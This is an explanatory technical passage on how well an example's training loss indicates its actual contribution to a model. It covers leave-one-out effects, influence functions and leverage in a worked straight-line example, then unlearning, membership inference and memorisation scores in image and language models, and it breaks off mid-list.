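# Training loss and the contribution of individual examples to a model's behaviour

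## What training loss measures and what an example's contribution is

Training loss is the penalty a model incurs on an example it was trained on. The lower the probability the model gives the correct answer, the larger the loss. An example's contribution is how much some behaviour of the model would change if the example had not been in the training data. Engineers who select training data, and researchers who try to make a model forget some of it, often use the loss as a proxy for the contribution. They do this because the loss is available immediately, while measuring the contribution properly requires retraining the model. How well the proxy works is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how the two quantities are defined.

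### Loss on one example, and the average that training minimises

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, of which a large language model has billions. For a classifier, a model that sorts inputs such as images into a fixed set of classes, the usual loss is cross-entropy. To compute it in the standard way, which *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) follows, one takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives to each class, multiplies it by 1 for the correct class and by 0 for all the others, adds up the results and reverses the sign. Every term but one vanishes, which leaves

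$$\text{loss} = -\log p_{\text{correct}}$$

where $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class.

A language model makes the same kind of prediction over and over, with the next token (a word or a piece of one) in place of the class. Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining*, accordingly define the loss on a text as a sum over its tokens, each predicted from the ones before it:

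$$f(x;\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1};\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Researchers often divide the sum by the number of tokens, so that long and short texts become comparable. Perplexity, a figure common in work on language models, is the exponential of that average.

A toy case makes the numbers concrete. Suppose the training data are ten sentences that begin "The bus was", eight ending in "late" and two in "early", and the model has a single parameter, the probability $p$ that the next word is "late". At $p = 0.8$ the loss on the last word (with natural logarithms) is

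- for a sentence ending in "late": $-\log 0.8 = 0.22$
- for a sentence ending in "early": $-\log 0.2 = 1.61$

Training minimises the average loss over the whole data set, not the loss on each example. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) writes this average as $L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \ell(z_i;\theta)$ for $n$ examples $z_i$. For the bus sentences, the average is 0.69 at $p = 0.5$ and reaches its minimum of 0.50 at $p = 0.8$. So even when perfectly trained, this model has a loss of 1.61 on each "early" sentence, because that ending is uncommon and the model has no way to tell the two "early" sentences from the rest.

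### Gradients

Training minimises the loss by following its gradient. The gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. In gradient descent, the training program averages the gradients of a batch of examples, multiplies the average by a small step size and subtracts the result from the parameters. Gradient ascent adds the result instead, which raises the loss on the chosen examples. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specialised data set.

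For the bus sentences, suppose training starts at $p = 0.5$. Each "late" sentence has a slope of −2 and each "early" sentence has a slope of +2. The average slope is −1.2, so a step size of 0.1 moves $p$ to 0.62. The steps then shrink until $p$ settles at 0.8. Each "late" sentence still has a slope of −1.25 there and each "early" sentence has a slope of +5, but the eight "late" slopes and two "early" slopes add up to zero. An example's loss is the height of its own curve at that value of $p$, while its pull on the model is the slope of the curve. In a model with many parameters, the pull also has a direction, which a single loss value doesn't include.

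### Contribution as a difference between two models

To define a contribution one needs a training procedure, a data set, a behaviour to measure, and a second model to compare with. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, treat the training procedure as a function that takes a data set and starting parameters and returns finished parameters. Run it on all the data, run it again with one example missing, and measure the behaviour both times. The difference is the leave-one-out effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, write it for a training example $z_i$ and a test example $z_{te}$ as

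$$\mathcal{I}_{LOO}(z_i, z_{te}) = \mathcal{L}(z_{te};\theta_{\mathcal{D}\setminus z_i}) - \mathcal{L}(z_{te};\theta)$$

where $\theta$ are the parameters after training on the full data set $\mathcal{D}$, and $\theta_{\mathcal{D}\setminus z_i}$ those after training without $z_i$. The test example is the query: the input or output whose dependence on the training data someone wants to explain. If the query's loss goes up when $z_i$ is missing, the value is positive and $z_i$ was helping; Hammoudeh and Lowd call such examples proponents, and those with negative values opponents. (Some papers subtract the other way round, which flips the signs.)

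Both losses in this formula are losses on the query. The loss on the training example appears only when the query is that example. The effect is then the example's self-influence, which some researchers take as the definition of memorisation.

We can do the retraining by hand for the bus sentences, because the best $p$ is always the share of "late" endings in the data.

| Sentence removed | Its training loss | Effect on the query "late" | Effect on the query "early" |
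|---|---|---|---|
| one ending in "late" | 0.22 | +0.03 | −0.11 |
| one ending in "early" | 1.61 | −0.11 | +0.59 |

Each sentence has one training loss, but the sign and size of its contribution depend on the query. In this small case, the sentence with the larger loss also has the larger effect on both queries. This is roughly the intuition behind using loss to indicate contribution, that an example has more effect when the rest of the data does not predict it.

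*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) allows the behaviour to be a loss, a prediction or any other function of the model. When nobody knows the correct answer to a query, one can compare the two models' outputs directly. Most research uses the loss on the query, according to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026). It describes work by Kowal and colleagues in which this choice mattered. Using the loss on test examples led to training examples about generic concepts in the query, while a measure built around the specific trait under study recovered that trait more directly.

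Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the model's architecture, the training algorithm, the rest of the data and even the random seed can also change an example's influence, sometimes a lot. The rest of the data matters because examples can stand in for one another, so the effect of removing a group can be far larger than the sum of its members' separate effects. Removing one of the two "early" sentences raises the loss on "early" by 0.59, but removing both makes the loss infinite, because the model then gives that ending zero probability.

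The seed matters because training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so the same data can produce different models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that an example's contribution is the change it makes to the distribution of possible models. In a small regression task, they found a training point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between separately trained models. A ranking based only on average predictions would have placed that point as fairly unimportant.

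Measuring the leave-one-out effect for every example takes $n+1$ training runs even if training has no randomness. If it does, one has to repeat each run and average the results. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing 50 individual examples from the training data of GPT2-small, a language model that is tiny by current standards. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one full model and 50 models with an example missing, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Nobody can do this for every example in the training data of a large language model. Researchers instead use influence estimates, which are scores meant to approximate the effect of removing an example without retraining the model for each one. The best known are influence functions, which start from the derivative of the trained parameters with respect to an example's weight.

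Some researchers question the retraining standard itself. Sindlinger and colleagues note that its results vary with randomness in retraining and that it does not capture group effects. Wei and colleagues add a more practical objection: people who download a finished model often cannot rerun its training. They suggest that such people instead measure the finished model's sensitivity to an example by continuing training with and without it and comparing the results. This is reasonable, but it measures what the example would do to the model now, which may differ from what it did during the original training.

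### Unlearning and membership inference

Unlearning aims to produce the same counterfactual model, one that behaves as if certain examples had never been in the training set. A company might need this when a person withdraws consent or a court orders it to delete data. The examples to remove are the forget set, and the remaining ones are the retain set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define exact unlearning as a procedure whose results have the same distribution as models trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Approximate unlearning allows a stated distance between the two distributions. Both are judged against retraining from scratch, which *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) calls by its common label, the "gold standard". *The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes that retraining for each request is often prohibitively expensive.

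Most methods therefore adjust the existing model. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* describes one such method, NegGrad+, which performs gradient ascent on the forget set and gradient descent on the retain set. The bus sentences show why the result needs to be compared with a retrained model. Suppose the forget set is one of the two "early" sentences. Retraining on the other nine gives $p = 0.89$. Starting from 0.8, one ascent step of size 0.01 on the forgotten sentence moves $p$ to 0.85, and a second moves it to 0.92, past the retrained value. The retrained model still assigns "early" a probability of one in nine because the other "early" sentence remains in the training data.

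Yoon and colleagues argue more generally that a model that refuses every question about the forgotten material can score very well on tests that count wrong or missing answers, yet be quite unlike the retrained model, which may still answer partly correctly. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of specified data, and use other words for refusals, suppressed outputs and edited facts. The narrower sense is the useful one here because only it refers to what particular examples contributed.

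Membership inference is the attempt to guess from a model's outputs whether a particular example was in its training data. It matters for privacy, and it is where the link between loss and training data is most direct. In the simplest method, one of many covered in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026), the attacker guesses that an example was a member if its loss is below a threshold. This works to some extent because models tend to have lower loss on examples they were trained on. It also produces many false alarms because, as *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains, some examples are easy for any model and others are hard, whether or not they were in the training data. Under the bus model, a new sentence ending in "late" has a loss of 0.22, while an "early" sentence that was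 in the data has a loss of 1.61. Attackers can correct for this by subtracting the example's loss under a second model that wasn't trained on it, which gives a calibrated loss.

Even a perfect membership test would not measure contribution, because an example can be in the training data and make almost no difference to any behaviour that anyone cares about.

### Why practitioners use loss anyway

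The main reason is that the loss is already available during training, while the alternative takes thousands of training runs. To train on an example, the program must first run the model on it and compare the output with the correct answer (the forward pass), which produces the loss. Sow and colleagues stress that weighting examples by loss therefore adds almost no computation. They also note that a large language model typically sees each text only once during its main training, so methods that need a history of each example's behaviour over many passes are of little use.

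Engineers use an example's training loss to decide whether to train on it, discard it, give it more weight or unlearn it. *DataFlex* (2026) cites a formal account in which selecting data is the same as reweighting it with weights of zero and one. Sow and colleagues tried several weighting rules. One raises the weight with the loss up to a cap, so that outliers do not dominate; another gives more weight to examples with middling loss; a third gives more weight to both extremes. Rules that gave less weight to low-loss examples tended to work best, with faster training and better models at sizes from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. These results are good evidence that such rules improve training, but much weaker evidence about individual examples, since a rule can help on average while ranking many of them wrongly.

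Practitioners also disagree, at least implicitly, about what a high or low loss means. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026), a survey of methods for choosing and improving training data, describes some work that treats high perplexity as a sign of noise, and so a reason to remove a text, and other work that treats it as a sign of difficulty, and so possibly a reason to keep it. Similarly, someone choosing data may take low loss to mean that the model has nothing left to learn from an example, while someone worried about privacy may take it to mean that the model has memorised the example. *Tokens for Learning, Tokens for Unlearning* (Tran, Liu and Xiong, 2025) uses low calibrated loss to choose which tokens to unlearn.

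Wu distinguishes an example's "difficulty" from its "value". Difficulty is how hard the example is for the model, and its usual measures include loss and perplexity. Value is the example's marginal contribution to performance, which people estimate with influence functions and similar tools. Wu expects the two to go together fairly often, reasoning that suitably difficult examples tend to be valuable. That is plausible, but the correlation could be strong for one kind of model or behaviour and absent for another.

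The nine cases that follow test it by comparing the loss on some examples with the measured or estimated effect of removing them. They also test the estimates, which sometimes fail. Where the evidence allows, they show whether models learned or unlearned better when engineers chose examples by estimated influence instead of by loss. The simplest case is a straight line fitted to a handful of points, where retraining takes a moment and the effect of removing a point is exact.

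## A straight-line fit: the point with little loss that sets the slope

Take the five points (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 2), (4, 1) and (15, 9), and fit a straight line to them by least squares. The model has two parameters, an intercept $a$ and a slope $b$, and predicts $\hat y = a + bx$. A point's residual is its $y$ minus the prediction, and its training loss is the square of that residual. Least squares picks the line with the smallest total loss, which here is

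$$\hat y = 0.154 + 0.569x$$

The first four points are close together with no upward trend, and the fifth is far to the right. Refitting the line five times, leaving out a different point each time, gives the exact leave-one-out effect of every point. Each effect in the table is the value after removal minus the value before.

| Point removed | Its training loss | Effect on the slope | Effect on the prediction at x = 15 | Effect on the prediction at x = 2.4 |
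|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1.63 | +0.058 | +0.20 | −0.53 |
| (2, 1) | 0.085 | −0.009 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| (3, 2) | 0.019 | +0.003 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| (4, 1) | 2.05 | −0.014 | +0.22 | +0.40 |
| (15, 9) | 0.095 | −0.769 | −9.69 | 0.00 |

The fourth point has the largest loss, about 22 times that of the last point. But removing the fourth point changes the slope by only 0.014, while removing the last changes it by 0.769, from 0.569 to −0.2. Dropping low-loss points on the assumption that the model had nothing left to learn from them would therefore remove the only evidence for an upward trend.

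### Leverage

The last point has a small loss because it pulls the line towards itself. Statisticians measure this pull with a quantity called leverage. If $x_i$ is the vector of inputs for example $i$ (here the constant 1 and the value of $x$) and the matrix $X$ has one such vector per row, the leverage is

$$h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$$

For a straight line this reduces to

$$h_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_i - \bar x)^2}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar x)^2}$$

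where $x_i$ is now just the point's position and $\bar x$ is the average position. In the example the average is 5 and the squared distances from it add up to 130. The last point has leverage 0.2 + 100/130 = 0.969, and the fourth has 0.2 + 1/130 = 0.208. The $y$ values play no part in this.

Leverage is also the rate at which the line follows a point. If the last point moved up by 1, the line at $x = 15$ would rise by 0.969. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, use an identity from the 1970s that turns this into a statement about residuals:

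$$e_i = (1 - h_i)\, e_{-i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the ordinary residual, and $e_{-i}$ is the point's distance from the line fitted to the other points. The first four points give the line $2 - 0.2x$, which predicts −1 at $x = 15$. The last point is at 9, so the line misses it by 10. Including the point in the fit raises the line there by 9.69 and leaves a residual of 0.31. The point's squared error falls from 100 when it is left out to 0.095, its training loss, when it is included. For the fourth point, the squared error falls only from 3.26 to 2.05.

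If an example's leverage is exactly 1, its residual is zero whatever the value of $y$. This happens, for instance, when only one example has some feature, so that the feature's parameter is used to fit that example alone.

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, combined the residual and the leverage into one measure of how far the whole set of parameters moves when a point goes:

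$$D_i = \frac{t_i^2}{p} \cdot \frac{h_i}{1-h_i}$$

where $t_i$ is the residual divided by its standard error and $p$ is the number of parameters. Cook's paper opens with four hypothetical points and asks which is most likely to be critical. Their squared residuals work out at 0.1, 0.75, 4.5 and 20.25, a range of about 200 to 1, and yet all four have the same $D$.

It also has a real example, Longley's data on US employment from 1947 to 1962. The largest residual is for 1956, but the years that most affect the fitted parameters are 1951 and 1962, which rank only fourth and seventh of the sixteen by size of residual. Even after each residual is divided by its standard error, 1956 still ranks first.

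### The effect depends on the query

The last point dominates the prediction at $x = 15$ but has no effect on the prediction at $x = 2.4$, because the lines with and without it cross there. Cook's paper measures the change in a prediction relative to that prediction's standard error, and finds that a point's effect is greatest at its own location. Elsewhere, the squared effect is proportional to the squared correlation between the prediction there and the prediction at the point's location. The predictions at 2.4 and 15 have a correlation of zero.

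The five training losses are a decent guide to how much each point affects the prediction at $x = 2.4$, in the middle of the clump, although they are badly misleading about the slope. The two points with large losses have the two largest effects on this prediction, but the one with the larger loss has the smaller effect.

If the behaviour of interest is the loss on a query, a point's contribution also depends on the query's correct answer. Removing the last point takes the prediction at $x = 15$ from 8.69 to −1. If the correct value is 9, the query's loss rises from 0.095 to 100, so the point was a proponent. If the correct value is 3, the loss falls from 32.4 to 16, so the point was an opponent.

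### Deriving the influence function

Working only from the finished model, influence functions use a derivative to estimate the result of refitting. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied the first derivative of a statistical estimate as a way to describe its robustness. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the idea to modern machine learning, taking the central formula from Cook and Weisberg's (1982) textbook *Residuals and Influence in Regression*.

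Let $R(\theta)$ be the average training loss and $\hat\theta$ the parameters that minimise it. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the new parameters $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ minimise $R(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)$. Every example starts with a weight of $1/n$, so $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$ altogether. At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

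Write $\Delta$ for the change $\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$ and expand both gradients around the old parameters:

$$\left[\nabla R(\hat\theta) + \epsilon \nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta)\right] + \left[H + \epsilon \nabla^2 \ell(z;\hat\theta)\right]\Delta \approx 0$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero because $\hat\theta$ was already a minimum. The term $\epsilon \nabla^2 \ell(z;\hat\theta)\,\Delta$ is a product of two small quantities, so the standard derivation drops it. That leaves

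$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ gives the estimated change in the parameters when $z$ goes. To get the change in some behaviour $f$, such as a prediction or the loss on a query, project the parameter change onto the gradient of $f$:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

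The example's gradient is its pull on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters, which is large in directions where the average loss is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply. The projection keeps only the part of that change that the query is sensitive to.

The training loss does not appear in the formula, but it matters indirectly because examples with a large loss often have a large gradient. Koh and Liang examined this in logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a class from a weighted sum of the inputs. They trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, then recomputed the influence estimates with parts of the formula removed. Without the factor that grows with training loss, many unimportant images looked influential. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image with the same label as the query looked helpful,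 although some were harmful.

The derivation requires a twice-differentiable loss and a unique minimum that training has reached. For the Hessian to have a usable inverse, it must be positive definite, which means the average loss curves upward in every direction. Removing the example must also change the model little enough that an estimate based on the derivative at $\epsilon = 0$ is still accurate at $\epsilon = -1/n$.

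The formula can fail when the loss lacks a second derivative. Koh and Liang trained a classifier with the hinge loss, which consists of two straight pieces and so has no curvature to measure, and the formula greatly overestimated the effects of removal. When they used a slightly smoothed version of the loss for the influence calculation alone, the correlation with retraining rose to 0.95. Neural networks break the other conditions too, since they have many minima and their training is random. Their Hessians are also too large to invert directly.

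### The estimate for the five points

A least-squares line meets every condition except possibly the last. The gradient of the squared loss is $-2e_i x_i$ and the Hessian is $\frac{2}{n}X^\top X$, so most of the constants cancel and the estimated change in the slope is $-(x_i - \bar x)\,e_i / 130$.

| Point removed | Estimated effect on the slope | True effect | True ÷ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
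| (1, 2) | +0.039 | +0.058 | 1.48 |
| (2, 1) | −0.007 | −0.009 | 1.37 |
| (3, 2) | +0.002 | +0.003 | 1.30 |
| (4, 1) | −0.011 | −0.014 | 1.26 |
| (15, 9) | −0.024 | −0.769 | 32.5 |

The influence function ranks the first point above the last, although the last point's true effect is 13 times larger. It does better than training loss, which also ranks the fourth point above the last, but it still misidentifies the most important point.

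The numbers in the right-hand column are exactly $1/(1-h_i)$, and they come from the term that the derivation dropped. With $\epsilon = -1/n$, that term subtracts the removed example's own curvature from the Hessian. The sum of squared distances from the average $x$ is 130 with the last point and only 5 without it, so almost all the resistance to a change of slope comes from the point that is about to go. The uncorrected formula leaves that resistance in place. A standard matrix identity, due to Sherman and Morrison, gives the corrected result:

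$$(X^\top X - x_i x_i^\top)^{-1} x_i = \frac{(X^\top X)^{-1} x_i}{1-h_i}$$

Multiplying −0.0237 by 32.5 gives −0.769, the true change. The corrected estimate equals one Newton step, which moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss on the remaining data. This approximation is exact for squared loss. For a wider class of models, *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) gives a similar expression, the example's gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Hessian computed without that example, plus a small error.

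### Loss multiplied by leverage

Self-influence is measured here as the rise in an example's own loss when it is removed. For linear regression, Dorseuil and colleagues derive the estimate $2e_i^2 h_i$, which is the training loss times twice the leverage. If all examples have about the same leverage, ranking them by loss and by this estimate gives the same order. The rankings can differ when some examples have unusual inputs and therefore higher leverage.

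For the last of the five points, the estimated rise in loss is 0.18, but the true rise is 99.9. The Newton version, $2e_i^2 h_i/(1-h_i)$, gives 5.96. The Newton step gets the parameters exactly right. The remaining error arises because this version multiplies the change in the prediction by the slope of the squared loss at the original residual of 0.31, although removing the point increases the residual to 10. Computing the loss directly from the corrected parameters avoids this error.

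Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of the 4,147 emails in a spam data set, then simulated a person checking emails and correcting the wrong labels. Checking in order of estimated self-influence repaired the data faster than checking in order of training loss.

Dorseuil and colleagues tried to find the 1% of training examples most exposed to membership inference, and used 200 reference models to determine which examples those were. Exposure doesn't match self-influence perfectly, but it depends heavily on how much an example's loss changes when it is removed from the training data. They applied their formulas only to the last layer of each network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the 5% of examples with the highest loss included 54% of the most exposed ones, and the top 5% by the Newton score included 63%. With 100 classes, the figures were 24% and 37%.

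Their scores beat loss in seven of eight settings, but in three of those seven, including a linear regression on house prices, the advantage was within the noise. In the eighth, a linear classifier on top of a frozen language model, loss did slightly better. Leverage therefore helps in some settings but not others, and it can fail to help even when the model is linear.

### Rescaled influence functions

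Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose restoring the missing factor. They compute the Newton estimate for each example separately and add the estimates when several examples are removed at once. In logistic regression and similar models, this only requires multiplying each ordinary estimate by $1/(1-h_i)$, where the leverage $h_i$ also depends on the model's predictions. This adds negligible computation because it reuses the same inverse Hessian.

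They tested the method with logistic regression on five data sets of images, emails and sounds. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, sometimes at random and sometimes in clusters or by estimated influence, and refitted the model each time. The rescaled estimates were close to the true changes in almost every case, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. In another test they added a wrongly labelled picture of a car or truck to the training data. The ordinary influence function tended to underestimate the effect of removing it, and the rescaled one came much closer.

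These results also help explain why ordinary influence functions often rank examples well despite getting the sizes wrong. If the factor $1/(1-h_i)$ is similar for all examples, the ranking is preserved. In the table above, the factor lies between 1.26 and 1.48 for the first four points, and the influence function ranks those four correctly. In the cat and dog images, the factors apparently varied enough for the ordinary method to misorder whole groups, while the rescaled method stayed accurate.

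A rough check is to compare the number of parameters with the number of examples. In ordinary linear regression the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so their average is $p/n$, which is 0.4 for the five points. Koh and Liang got a close match with retraining for a digit classifier with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins trained on smaller and smaller samples of film reviews and found that the ordinary estimates got worse. A stronger penalty on large parameters, which reduces the effect of any one example, made the two methods agree again. Even when the average is low, a single example can have a leverage near 1.

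The rescaled method corrects for each example's curvature but not for overlap between examples. If the data contain a second copy of (15, 9), the slope is 0.581, and removing either copy lowers it by just 0.012 because the line still has to fit the other copy. Adding the two estimates predicts a fall of 0.024 if both are removed, but the true fall is 0.781. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that their method stays close to a full Newton step, but the proof assumes little overlap between different examples, and the permitted error grows with the square of the number removed. A Newton step for the pair would be exact here, but it needs a new inverse Hessian for every group, which takes a lot of compute when there are many groups to compare.

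A follow-up, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* by Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), derives how the errors scale in logistic regression with $d$ randomly distributed features. When one of $n$ examples is removed, the typical error is of order $d/n^2$ for the Newton step and $d^{3/2}/n^2$ for the influence function, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 features, the influence function's error is larger by a factor of about 100.

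For groups of $k$ examples, they suggest also multiplying the rescaled estimate by $n/(n-k)$, because removing many examples shrinks the whole Hessian. In tests with random groups, on artificial data and on film reviews, this second correction made the estimate nearly as accurate as the Newton step. For the duplicated point, the factor is 6/4, which raises the predicted fall in the slope only from 0.024 to 0.036.

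## Image classifiers: low loss on memorised images, high loss on mislabelled and rare ones

An example with a leverage of 1 has zero training loss whatever its label. Such examples are unusual in a straight-line fit, but large image classifiers come close to zero loss on almost every training image. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, note that standard training typically reaches 95–100% accuracy on the training set. The networks usually fit even mislabelled images and images with no recognisable features of their class.

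Removing an image from the training set changes little if the other images are enough to predict its label, but it turns a right answer into a wrong one if the network could learn the label only from that image. After training, both kinds of image have a loss near zero, though the tiny differences that remain were enough for Dorseuil and colleagues to find some of the most exposed images by loss alone.

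### The memorisation score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined a score that separates the two kinds of image. For an image $x_i$ with label $y_i$ in a training set $S$, it is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow S}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \leftarrow S \setminus i}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

where $h$ is a network trained on the data set under the arrow, and the probability covers the randomness of training. This is self-influence, with the chance of a correct answer as the behaviour instead of the loss.

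Suppose networks trained with a certain photograph of a bee classify it correctly 99% of the time, and networks trained without it only 20%. Its score is the difference, 0.79. A more typical bee might get 99% and 98%, for a score of 0.01. When networks fit all their training images, the first accuracy is close to 100% for every image, so nearly all the variation in the score comes from the accuracy of networks trained without the image. The training loss doesn't measure that accuracy, because it comes from a network trained with the image.

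*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) objects that the score really measures generalisation, meaning whether a network can learn to classify the image from the rest of the data. This is a fair criticism of the score's name, but not of its use for measuring contribution, because the effect of removing an image depends on whether the remaining data is enough to classify it.

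### Estimating the score from random subsets

Getting every score to within a standard error of 0.1 by leaving out one image at a time would take about 5 million training runs for a set of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang reuse the same networks for every image instead:

1. Draw many random subsets, each with 70% of the training images.
2. Train one network on each subset.
3. For each image, find the share of correct answers among the networks whose subset contained it, and the share among the networks whose subset did not.
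4. Subtract the second share from the first.

They trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100 (50,000 small photographs in 100 classes), 4,000 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 2,000 for ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs). Each CIFAR-100 image was in about 2,800 of the subsets and missing from about 1,200, so the standard error of its score is below 0.02. The same networks can also be used to measure the influence of any training image on any test image, if step 3 counts correct answers on the test image.

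The estimate differs slightly from the definition because it measures an image's effect in a data set that is 30% smaller. This seems to matter little for the ranking. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) removed each of 150 random CIFAR-100 images in turn and retrained, and the estimates closely tracked the results, although it retrained only one network per image. Researchers still compare new measures with the published scores. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026), for instance, does so for a geometric measure that needs only one trained network.

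Retraining only a network's last layer misses nearly all the memorised images. Feldman and Zhang trained a single network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster than retraining the whole network, but it found just 38 images with a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for full retraining. The frozen layers had already learned to place the memorised images close to others of their class, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training removed almost none of its effect.

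Other substitutes that take little compute work better. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* also found that the training step after which a network always classifies an image correctly is a good proxy for the image's memorisation score. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, lists several such measures, including one that adds up an image's right and wrong answers over the course of training. The history of an example's loss can therefore contain information that its final value does not. Influence functions can also work, even though neural networks violate their assumptions. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) used them to estimate self-influence on CIFAR-10 and got the same pattern as Feldman and Zhang when it removed the top-ranked images.

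### What happens when memorised images go

The 18,099 images make up 36% of CIFAR-100. About 32% of ImageNet images have a score of at least 0.3, but very few MNIST digits have high scores. Feldman and Zhang looked at samples and found that images with scores near 0 were clearly typical, while those near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled.

They then removed the memorised images and retrained. On ImageNet, removing the 32% of training images with the highest memorisation scores lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 when the same number were removed at random. A rule that discarded low-loss images as already learned could remove many of the memorised ones. But the 0.8-point gap is modest, so a high score is only a weak sign that an image helps the model classify others.

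Measuring influence on test images picks out far fewer training images. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 964 memorised training images that each raised the accuracy on some test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They report that removing these images lowered test accuracy by 2.46 points, about as much as removing 11,000 random images. Nearly all of the drop came from the 888 test images they had helped this much, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. For 774 of those 888, only one training image had such a large effect.

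The 964 images were chosen by their effect on the same test set, so the result is better evidence that the estimates are accurate than that these images would be as valuable elsewhere. Near-duplicates also contribute to the result. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-identical images or photographs from the same series, but more than 80% of the pairs were below that level.

### Near-duplicates

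Near-duplicates within the training set cause a different problem, because each one masks the effect of removing the other, as the two copies of (15, 9) did in the straight-line fit. Suppose a network needs at least one of two identical photographs in its training data to classify a rare object correctly. Each photograph then has a leave-one-out effect of zero.

Training on random subsets reduces this masking but doesn't eliminate it. If an image has two copies and each subset holds 70% of the data, a network trained without one copy also lacks the other about 30% of the time, so each copy scores 0.3. With subsets of 50%, each scores 0.5. With five copies, the score at 50% falls to 0.06, because leaving one out only has an effect when the other four are also missing.

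Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured the masking in a small language model and then looked for it in images. They fine-tuned the language model 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. 1,000 of the records were unique. The other 500 formed 100 groups of five, each with an original answer and four versions of it with one token changed. Self-influence here is the rise in a record's loss when that record is left out of training. BLEU measures how closely the wording of the model's answer matches that of the true one.

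| | Self-influence | BLEU | Largest influence ÷ second largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique records | 1.41 | 0.07 | 9.1 |
| Records with near-duplicates | 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.3 |

The records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of the unique records, yet the model reproduced their answers far more closely. Their training loss also fell more sharply. Low loss was therefore a better warning here than high self-influence that the model might repeat its training data.

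Meeus and colleagues argue for looking at the influence of every training example on the target, not just the target's self-influence. The ratio in the last column is a simple way to do this, because a value near 1 means that another example matters about as much as the target itself. They computed the ratio for 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, again with 1,000 networks. Among images with above-median self-influence, the one with the lowest ratio had an effect of 0.6680 on its own loss, and a near-duplicate in the training set had an effect of 0.6681 on that loss. The five images with the next lowest ratios also had lookalikes.

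### Removing the most exposed images exposes others

Images that are merely similar can also mask each other. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how reliably a membership inference attack could detect them. The attack compares a network's output on an image with the outputs of networks trained with and without that image, so how reliably it detects an image is closely related to the image's self-influence. They removed the 5,000 most reliably detected images, trained new networks on the other 45,000 and repeated the attack.

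With a threshold that gives one false alarm per 10,000 non-members, the attack detected 1.5% of the training images before any were removed. It originally detected only 0.1% of the 45,000 that were kept, so one would expect the same rate after the removal. The actual rate was 0.6%, so removing the most exposed images had made others easier to detect.

Carlini and colleagues tested several simpler explanations:

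- Noise in the ranking was tiny. Two independent sets of 100,000 networks agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 images.
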